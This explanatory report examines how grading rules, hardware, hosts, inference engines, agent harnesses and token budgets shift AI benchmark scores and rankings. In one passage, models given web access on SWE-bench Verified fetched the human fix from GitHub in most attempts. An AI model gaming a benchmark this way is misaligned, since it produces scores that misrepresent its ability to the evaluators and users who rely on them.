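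Graders also need a rule for replies in which they can't find an answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) compares two such rules on MMAD, a benchmark of questions about images. One rule assigns the reply to one of the options anyway, and the other treats it as unanswered. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under the first rule and 44.4% under the second, while Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%. The rule made no difference for three other models, which replied with a clear option letter. Because the effect varies between models, the choice of rule can change their ranking.

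A third method scores the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters instead of its written reply. On MMLU, Verma got 77.2% for Qwen3-14B from its written answers but 21.1% from the probabilities. The second score was low because the grader measured the probabilities at a point where the model was not about to output a letter. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B.

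Rigid grading accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier researchers found. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the prompt. When they graded four open models on ARC-Challenge by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, the average rank correlation between prompts was only 0.30. It rose to 0.92 when another language model graded the written answers.

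The result was weaker on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. It reached 0.90 only after Hua and colleagues added three commercial models, perhaps because those were further apart from the rest. People also checked one model's answers to 50 of the questions. The model was right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of them. So wording does change individual answers to hard questions, even if many of the changes cancel out in the average.

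Programming benchmarks usually grade with unit tests, like those in SWE-bench. These accept solutions written in different ways, but they can fail correct code if a test is broken or does not work on the evaluator's computers. Meta repaired five SWE-bench Verified tasks, two of which had failed on its system because of internet access problems. It also rewrote a Terminal-Bench 2.0 test script that could not install the right software on machines without graphics processors.

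According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the missing 23 it could solve. That range is wider than many of the leads in launch tables.

Evaluators often use a second language model to grade open-ended answers. The grader receives the question, a reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. Meta used OpenAI's o3-mini for this on Humanity's Last Exam, as the official protocol requires, and gpt-oss-120b for questions about charts. Such graders tend to reject correct answers when the reference answer is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that relied only on reference answers wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and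 wrongly accepted five.

The wording of the grader's instructions can also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared models as graders and found that rephrasing their instructions moved GPT-4o between first and third place for grading factual answers, but did not change the order of the graders for dialogue.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when graders had the official answer and a marking scheme, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and cheap models graded about as well as the best ones. Removing the marking scheme made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well made the grades unreliable and too generous.

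A grader that is equally strict with every model does little harm to a ranking. Bias is more worrying, since researchers have found that models used as graders can give higher scores to longer answers and to answers from their own model family.

### Hardware

Agent benchmark scores also depend on the computer the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began after the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

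Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. But the software that runs a container requires both a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider allowed temporary overruns.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. The score rose by 6 points in total, too much to attribute to chance.

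Raising the resource limit to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and the score changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on course for a solution when it hit the memory limit. Removing the limit altogether then raised the score by almost 4 points but reduced errors by only 1.6 points, so fewer crashes cannot explain the whole gain. It in effect made the tasks easier, because the agent could now install large software packages, start resource-intensive processes and run tests that need a lot of memory.

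One task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how memory limits could affect a ranking. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. The tighter the limit, the more it favors economical models over those that make good use of heavy tools.

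Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in several of its own models but varied in size. It had not rigorously tested other developers' models. Hardware could therefore plausibly change how models rank, but Anthropic reported no case in which two models changed places.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline.

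*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) also reports that removing the limits on memory and agents' time on Terminal-Bench raised scores by about 5 to 10 points across models. Most of the gain came from a few tasks where agents repeatedly ran out of time. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which also studied Terminal-Bench, found that the weakest agents failed mainly by running out of time rather than submitting wrong answers. That analysis excluded about 27% of attempts because the infrastructure had failed. Counting them as zeros would have produced much lower scores.

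Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Developers also don't always follow the benchmark's hardware recommendations. For example, Meta gave every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task six processor cores and 8 GB of memory, although the benchmark recommends specific amounts for each task.

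### Hosting

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI tested several such models, including gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. It averaged four runs for each and kept everything else the same. Every model's score varied by host.

Many of the causes were mundane. Some hosts rejected requests that came too quickly, some returned empty or unfinished replies, and some enforced a shorter output limit than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three effort levels. Hosts also handled GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than established ones, which is a problem for independent testers, who want to publish results as soon as a model comes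 out. Epoch AI's experiment probably overstates the problem for its own published scores, because the experiment counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, whereas Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before reporting a score.

Artificial Analysis (2026) has since measured this loss of accuracy by comparing each host with a reference installation of the official model, which it runs itself, on tests of tool use, hard academic questions and long documents. *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports that ten of 15 hosts reached between 97% and 104% of the reference score, while Together AI reached 81% and Google Vertex 78%. On the tool-use test, some hosts scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference installation. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the strictest limits on reply length got half the reference score or less on the academic questions because they cut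 replies short. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference score.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* sets each host to its highest available reasoning mode and output limit, so careless settings by the tester are unlikely to explain these losses.

Evaluators who run an open model on their own computers still have to choose an inference engine, the software that executes the model, and this choice can change the score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with a reference implementation, using the same weights, prompts and hardware. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small model derived from DeepSeek R1 that scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference implementation and 61.87% with the Ollama engine.

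Two hidden defaults in Ollama, a repetition penalty and an extra token at the start of the prompt, explained much of the gap. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the token raised it by 7.35. Differences in how engines round and order their calculations are harder to remove, and a single such change moved GPQA Diamond scores by up to about 3.5 points. Among 2,257 papers that used locally run open models and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

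The interface between the evaluator and the model can matter just as much. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, reported that its M2 model scored 87 on τ²-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user, when the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step. Without that reasoning, it scored 64. Dropping the reasoning also lowered M2's score by 12.6 points on the web research test BrowseComp, but by only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's widely copied Chat Completions interface had no way to pass the reasoning back, so an evaluator who used it for every model to treat them equally would have handicapped M2.

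MiniMax had a commercial reason to recommend its own interface, but OpenAI also reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface. Epoch AI describes using the older Chat Completions interface for the OpenAI models on its benchmarking hub. Even an independent re-test can therefore produce a score that is too low.

### Which effects can change the order

A change in test conditions reverses the order of two models only if it helps the lower-scoring model more, by more than the gap between their scores. For current frontier models, changes to the temperature or the wording of a multiple-choice question seem to have too little effect to do this unless the models are nearly tied. The same is probably true of the choice of grader, when it has complete reference answers, and of extra memory on SWE-bench. Even across the engines that Pape and colleagues compared,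 their five models kept the reference order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was on GPQA Diamond, where two models that were five questions apart swapped places.

The effects that can reorder models are those that stop a model from finishing its work or getting credit for its answer: short output limits, rigid answer matching, tight memory or time limits, lost reasoning and faulty hosts. They can lower one model's score by 20 points and leave another's unchanged. A careful evaluator can catch many of them by reading the failed attempts, but developers have more reason to do this for their own models than for a competitor's.

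Wang and colleagues found that models' ranking could change with how they were accessed. They sent the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API, the connection that programs use, and through the chat website. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 on the website. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the website used exactly the same version of each model. Adding approximate copies of the websites' hidden instructions to the API requests did not close the accuracy gap.

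Across nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two routes averaged 0.52. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

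## The harness around the model

Epoch AI considers the harness the biggest single influence on how well an agent performs on a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Many leads in launch tables are much smaller. Switching harnesses can change a ranking if it affects some models more than others, and results from recent experiments differ on how often this happens.

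### What a harness does

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, break the work of a harness down into separate functions. During one task, it does roughly the following:

1. It presents the task by assembling everything the model will read: the instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of earlier steps.
2. It works out from the model's reply which tool the model wants to use, checks that the action is allowed, and runs it.
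3. It turns the result into something the model can read, for instance by trimming a long error log.
4. It keeps notes and files from one step to the next. When the record grows too long for the model to read at once, many harnesses shorten the older parts (compaction).
5. It handles failures, such as a garbled command or an incomplete reply, by retrying, asking the model to correct itself, or giving up.
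6. It decides when to stop, and hands the result to the grader.

Small differences in these steps can matter a lot to one model and hardly at all to another. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 workplace tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. In the Goose runs the researchers inspected, the model tried 69 times to call a tool that did not exist, almost always one for reading files. OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose models have to read text files through the command line, which other models worked out. These failed calls occurred on 33 of 261 tasks, so they explain only part of the gap. In other Goose runs, Qwen made the right decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote its plan down.

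Compaction can also remove a tool's output before the model has seen it. The Nanobot harness did this in 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replacing the output with a notice that it had been shortened.

### Three designs on the same questions

The most common design is a single loop, known as ReAct. The model takes an action, reads the result, chooses the next action, and continues until it submits an answer.

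A second design gives the same model three roles, each with its own instructions. A planner writes a short list of next steps, an actor carries them out with tools and proposes an answer, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In a third design, the model first writes a complete plan without access to tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared these three designs in a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis on public record before data collection began. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and gave each of five models three attempts at every question in each harness, for a planned total of 6,255 attempts. GAIA's official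 scorer graded the answers.

These are the results at Level 2, leaving out attempts lost to a software defect:

| Model | Single loop | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |

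Each column has a different leader. Opus scores 28 points higher with its best harness than with its worst, the largest gap in the experiment, while the gap for GPT-5.5 is only 6 points.

Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model at Level 1, and Haiku's was 25. The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness failed. It held for the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. A statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the harness affected all models equally. However, because GPT-5.5 had a small gap, the results do not support the opposite rule, that stronger models depend more on the harness.

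The other two predictions concerned particular designs. Starace expected the three-role harness to beat the single loop at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2, it clearly beat the single loop only with the Claude models, and the gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Starace also expected planning first to help on questions with attached documents. It did not, but there were only 16 such questions.

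The single loop also made the most tool calls, averaging 22 per attempt at Level 2, against about nine for the three-role harness and six for planning first. When a tool call failed, the single loop still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the other two. The rater may have caught some errors, but Starace did not test this.

Starace turned reasoning off for all models in the experiment to control costs, whereas developers usually publish scores at high reasoning effort. A separate planning step plausibly helps more when a model can't think at length before it acts, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on.

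The harnesses also had different tools. The single loop had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Opus's 28 points therefore reflect both the design and the tools. The comparison between the other two harnesses is less affected by tool differences, and the effect still varies by model. Haiku scored 26 points lower with planning first than with three roles, while Gemini scored 11 points higher.

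The defect matters most for the ranking. Claude models failed to finish 348 of the planned attempts, and no other models had unfinished attempts. In 314 cases, Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own published software could not read. If these attempts count as wrong answers, Opus's gap at Level 2 shrinks from 28 points to 14, and its score in the three-role harness falls to 69.8%, behind both GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Starace treats the figures that exclude the lost attempts as the corrected ones. They may somewhat overstate the Claude models' performance, because the error arose while agents were fetching web pages during long runs, which are probably more common on hard questions. But the reversal between GPT-5.5 and Gemini does not depend on the defect, since both models completed every attempt. GPT-5.5 led by 7.0 and 2.7 points in the first two harnesses and trailed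 by 3.8 in the third, though the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance on 86 questions.

### Access to tools

Taking tools away can lower a score even more than changing the design of the loop. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% on MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark, with tools and 38% without them. Tools matter especially for engineering problems because many require calculations that a model does much more reliably by running code. A table that listed one model's score with tools next to another's without them could show a 36-point gap between two equally capable models.

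Once a model has the essential tools, giving it more may add little to its score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study of SWE-bench Verified in which capable models did as well with only a command line as with a larger set of tools, and at lower cost.

A tool can also change what a benchmark measures. When Liu and Han first ran SWE-bench Verified with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the human programmer's fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and disabled network access.

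### How scores can change while the order stays the same

A harness can have a large effect on scores and none on the ranking. In this invented example, moving from the basic harness to either of the others raises the average score by 10 points:

| Model | Basic harness | Harness that helps all equally | Harness that suits B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| B | 55 | 65 | 73 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 50 |

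The second harness adds 10 points to every model, so A stays 5 points ahead of B. The third also adds 10 points on average, but it adds 2 to A, 18 to B and 10 to C, which puts B in front. Whether a harness changes the order therefore depends on how much its effect varies between models, not on its average effect.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* puts this into a formula. It treats a result as the sum of several influences, including the model's general strength, the harness's general strength, and how well the two suit each other. If the benchmark has very many tasks, the agreement between two harnesses about the order of models approaches

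ρ = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(fit)]

Here σ²(model) is the variance in the models' general strength and σ²(fit) is the variance due to how well particular models and harnesses suit each other. If the two are equal, ρ is 0.5. The harness's general strength does not appear, because it shifts every model by the same amount.

The formula also shows why adding tasks cannot fix the problem. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, the study estimates that infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The same nine benchmarks rank complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. So a leaderboard that ranks systems reliably can still be a poor guide to which model is best. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had been run with only two harnesses.

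Both patterns occur in real results. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues cite scores from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, one built for software repair and one for general use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the first and 34% in the second, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22 points. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so a model that started 13 points behind it and lost only 34 would have overtaken it.

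### Evidence that the order holds

Starace cites Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* as evidence that rankings stay stable when the harness changes. The study covers 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, but it does not test that claim.

Ndzomga wanted to make benchmarks cheaper by running only some of the tasks. To test this, Ndzomga selected tasks using results from all harnesses except one, then checked whether scores on those tasks ranked the agents in the remaining harness in the same order as their scores on the full benchmark. The two rankings agreed closely, even though predictions of the scores themselves became much worse.

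This shows that a subset of tasks can recover a ranking even in an unfamiliar harness. But each "agent" in the study is a fixed pair of model and harness, so the result does not show that models keep their ranking from one harness to another. Also, seven of the eight benchmarks had only two harnesses.

Liu and Han provide a more direct test, with a control that most earlier studies lacked. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, and also ran the same model in the same harness again to see how much scores changed by chance. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full coding products. The third, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four of them also attempted the rest of the benchmark, with these results:

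| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |

(Where there were two runs, the table gives their average. The Opus scores cover 391 tasks instead of about 445.)

The models rank in the same order in all three harnesses. In eight of the 12 comparisons of the same model in two harnesses, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode. Many of its replies hit the output limit there, and OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same system.

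This suggests that some of the large harness effects in earlier studies were partly chance. Others may come from a harness that is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han point to a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

Scores also depended more on the model than on the harness across a wider range of benchmarks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in its developer's own harness and in a common one, Terminus-2. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the range of the model effects was 5.2 times that of the harness effects. That ratio depends on the choice of models, which ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and it would be lower for models of similar ability.

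In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses. Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of –0.76. This fits Epoch AI's view that the harness matters most for weaker models. Starace predicted the same pattern but did not find it at Level 2. The two experiments used different models, tasks and reasoning settings, so neither settles whether the harness matters less for stronger models.

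### Where the order changes

The *Harness-Bench* ranking is less stable below first place. Kimi-K3 came ninth of ten in Claude Code but third in OpenCode, where it scored 9.5 points higher. The improvement is probably real, but its exact place in OpenCode is uncertain because the third, fourth and fifth models were within about half a point of each other and each model attempted each task only once.

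On a small test, a single run can easily reverse the ranking of models by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the ranking of GPT-4o and two Claude models depended on the harness. But the test had only 15 tasks, and repeating one setup unchanged moved Claude Sonnet's score from 73.3% to 86.7%.

Some ranking reversals persist when researchers repeat the runs. In two runs on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks with mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21 and 20, while HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24. With OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 27 both times, while HY4 solved 21 and 24.

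In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues ran every combination four times and found much larger effects. These are the average scores of two models on 45 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long records:

| Benchmark and harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair, Codex CLI | 36.1% | 30.6% |
| Software repair, OpenCode | 32.2% | 62.8% |
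| LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI | 50.7% | 87.0% |
| LOCA-Bench, OpenCode | 31.0% | 21.0% |

MiniMax leads by about 30 points on software repair in OpenCode and by 36 on LOCA-Bench in Codex CLI, but it trails on software repair in Codex CLI and on LOCA-Bench in OpenCode. Which harness is better for MiniMax therefore depends on the task.

A poor fit between a model and its harness can be hard to spot because the agent may appear to finish normally. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 finished all 400 of its Codex CLI runs properly but scored only 12.0. In OpenCode, it finished 88% of runs properly and scored 70.4. In some Codex CLI runs, the model's reasoning mentioned a next action but its reply contained none. Most of the gap remains unexplained, because only 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs had this problem and they scored about as badly as the rest.

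Mixing scores from different harness setups can also reverse the order of two models, even if the order is the same within each setup. Shi and colleagues condensed their collection into 82 hard tasks and ran nine models on them. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 28.0% to 20.7% when each ran in its developer's harness, and by 19.5% to 15.9% when both ran in Terminus-2. The top five models kept the same order both times. But a table that took GPT-5.5's score from Terminus-2 and Opus 4.8's from Claude Code would put Opus ahead, by 20.7% to 19.5%. Launch tables that copy rivals' scores can easily mix harnesses like this.

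## Token budgets, reasoning effort and repeated attempts

Two evaluators can run the same model in the same harness on the same tasks and get different scores if one lets the model use more computation before grading it. Researchers call this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

A model can use test-time compute to reason for longer. Writing out intermediate steps lets it split up a problem, check a calculation or abandon a bad approach, and the reasoning-effort setting controls how much of this reasoning it does. A larger token budget also lets an agent work for longer, so it can run more commands, read more files and recover from more mistakes. Compaction can make these long sessions more productive. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction.

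The evaluator can also let the model reconsider after submitting an answer and submit another, or can run the model several times in parallel and pick one of the answers. The score then depends on how the evaluator counts the attempts.

### Pass@k and majority voting

Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt. Evaluators often run each task several times and average the results, which makes pass@1 more precise but does not raise it on average. Pass@k is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a task and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

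1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all tasks. Evaluators do not know p, so they run n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k for the task as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success.

Suppose two models both solve 40% of tasks at pass@1. The first always solves the same 40%, while the second has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt. At pass@5, the first still scores 40%, but the second scores 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%.

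Pass@k gives full credit for one right answer among several wrong ones. It therefore reflects what a user could get from the model only if the user can tell which answer is right, for instance by running tests. Majority voting needs no such check, because the system submits the most common answer. With five votes, the consistent model still scores 40%. The variable model's score depends on whether its wrong answers match. If it always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the vote is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. If no two wrong answers match and the system breaks ties at random, the vote is right about 71% of the time.

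Developers sometimes mix these measures in one table. Meta reported single-attempt scores for the first Muse Spark on most benchmarks, but pass@2 on ARC-AGI-2 and pass@5 on ZeroBench, a set of 100 questions about images. In both cases it followed the benchmark's own convention.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examines how much scores depend on the token budget. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six of the models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five benchmarks in one simple harness. For the other two benchmarks, which test cybersecurity, they reused AISI's earlier runs, with ten models on one and five on the other.

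Each attempt on the five main benchmarks had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the harness summarized older text when the transcript passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if a second model judged that it kept submitting the same answer. Every model attempted every task ten times. Five attempts gave feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct, and the other five confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

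McFadyen and colleagues describe their budgets as 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. This is true of some benchmarks, but on the two programming benchmarks the new budget was less than twice the top of the usual range. These are the average gains from the usual budget (the top of the range, where there is one) to the new one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
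|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. The Terminal-Bench score rose by 1.3 points with a budget increase of only 37%, so its gain per tenfold increase was almost as large as FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

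Published runs of SWE-bench Pro use from about 0.5 million to 16 million tokens, so two evaluators can follow normal practice and still give their models very different budgets. AISI's research summary *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as having levelled off if, at the largest budget, the score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, none had levelled off at 10 million. The ten models that AISI tested on 71 short hacking challenges had not levelled off either, even at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On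 Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

The seventh benchmark, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network (a cyber range) that the agent attacks in 32 steps. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. OpenAI cites a cyber-range evaluation by AISI in which raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so OpenAI advises against treating such a score as the limit of the model's ability.

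### What feedback does to the meaning of a score

Most benchmarks give a model only one submission, but scores on all five main benchmarks rose when models could resubmit. The gains ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-bench Pro, further submissions added 14.4 points, while extra tokens beyond the usual range added almost nothing.

Feedback on correctness made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback, roughly doubling the score, and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

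A score with feedback measures how often a model finds the right answer when it can reliably learn that its earlier answers were wrong. This is realistic for an agent that can run a complete set of software tests or check a formal proof, but much less so for a model answering an expert question without an answer key. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could otherwise have tried each option in turn.

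Even the scores without feedback are more generous than usual, because a correct submission earned credit if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-bench Pro.

They also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% at pass@1 to 60.6% at pass@10, but added less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. Because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress, ten attempts became better than one only at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and above 23 million on SWE-bench Pro.

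On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt. Comparing models by pass@10 therefore tends to narrow the gap between generations.

### Fixed budgets and newer models

A small token budget often hides more of what newer models can do than of what older models can do. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that separate the strongest models from the rest.

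On the hacking challenges, AISI measured how long a task, in human working time, each model could complete with 80% reliability. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Progress among the best models released over the past year also appeared faster with the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper.

In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained more from extra tokens on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench the gain depended little on a model's release date. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest hacking challenges with only 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks were too easy for the token budget to matter much for these two models.

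Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets than older ones. This suggests that the score gap between successive generations usually widens as the budget grows, so a small budget would understate the newer model's lead but not reverse it. This pattern may not hold for models of similar strength from different developers, which are the ones launch tables usually compare.

### When performance curves cross

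A larger token budget, like a change of harness, can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, A gains 6 points from each tenfold increase in the budget and B gains 12:

| Token budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 28% |
| 1 million | 46% | 40% |
| 10 million | 52% | 52% |
| 100 million | 58% | 64% |

Model A leads model B by 6 points with a token budget of 1 million, the two tie at 10 million, and B leads by 6 at 100 million. A launch table that compared A's score at 10 million tokens with B's at 1 million would show A ahead by 12 points, although both scores would be accurate.

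In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) measured how model rankings change with the limit on reply length. They ran four open models on three benchmarks at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B led gpt-oss-20b by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but at 1,024 tokens gpt-oss-20b scored 92.3% and led every other model by at least 12 points. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama led by 15 points at 1,024 tokens and trailed by less than 4 at 4,096, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

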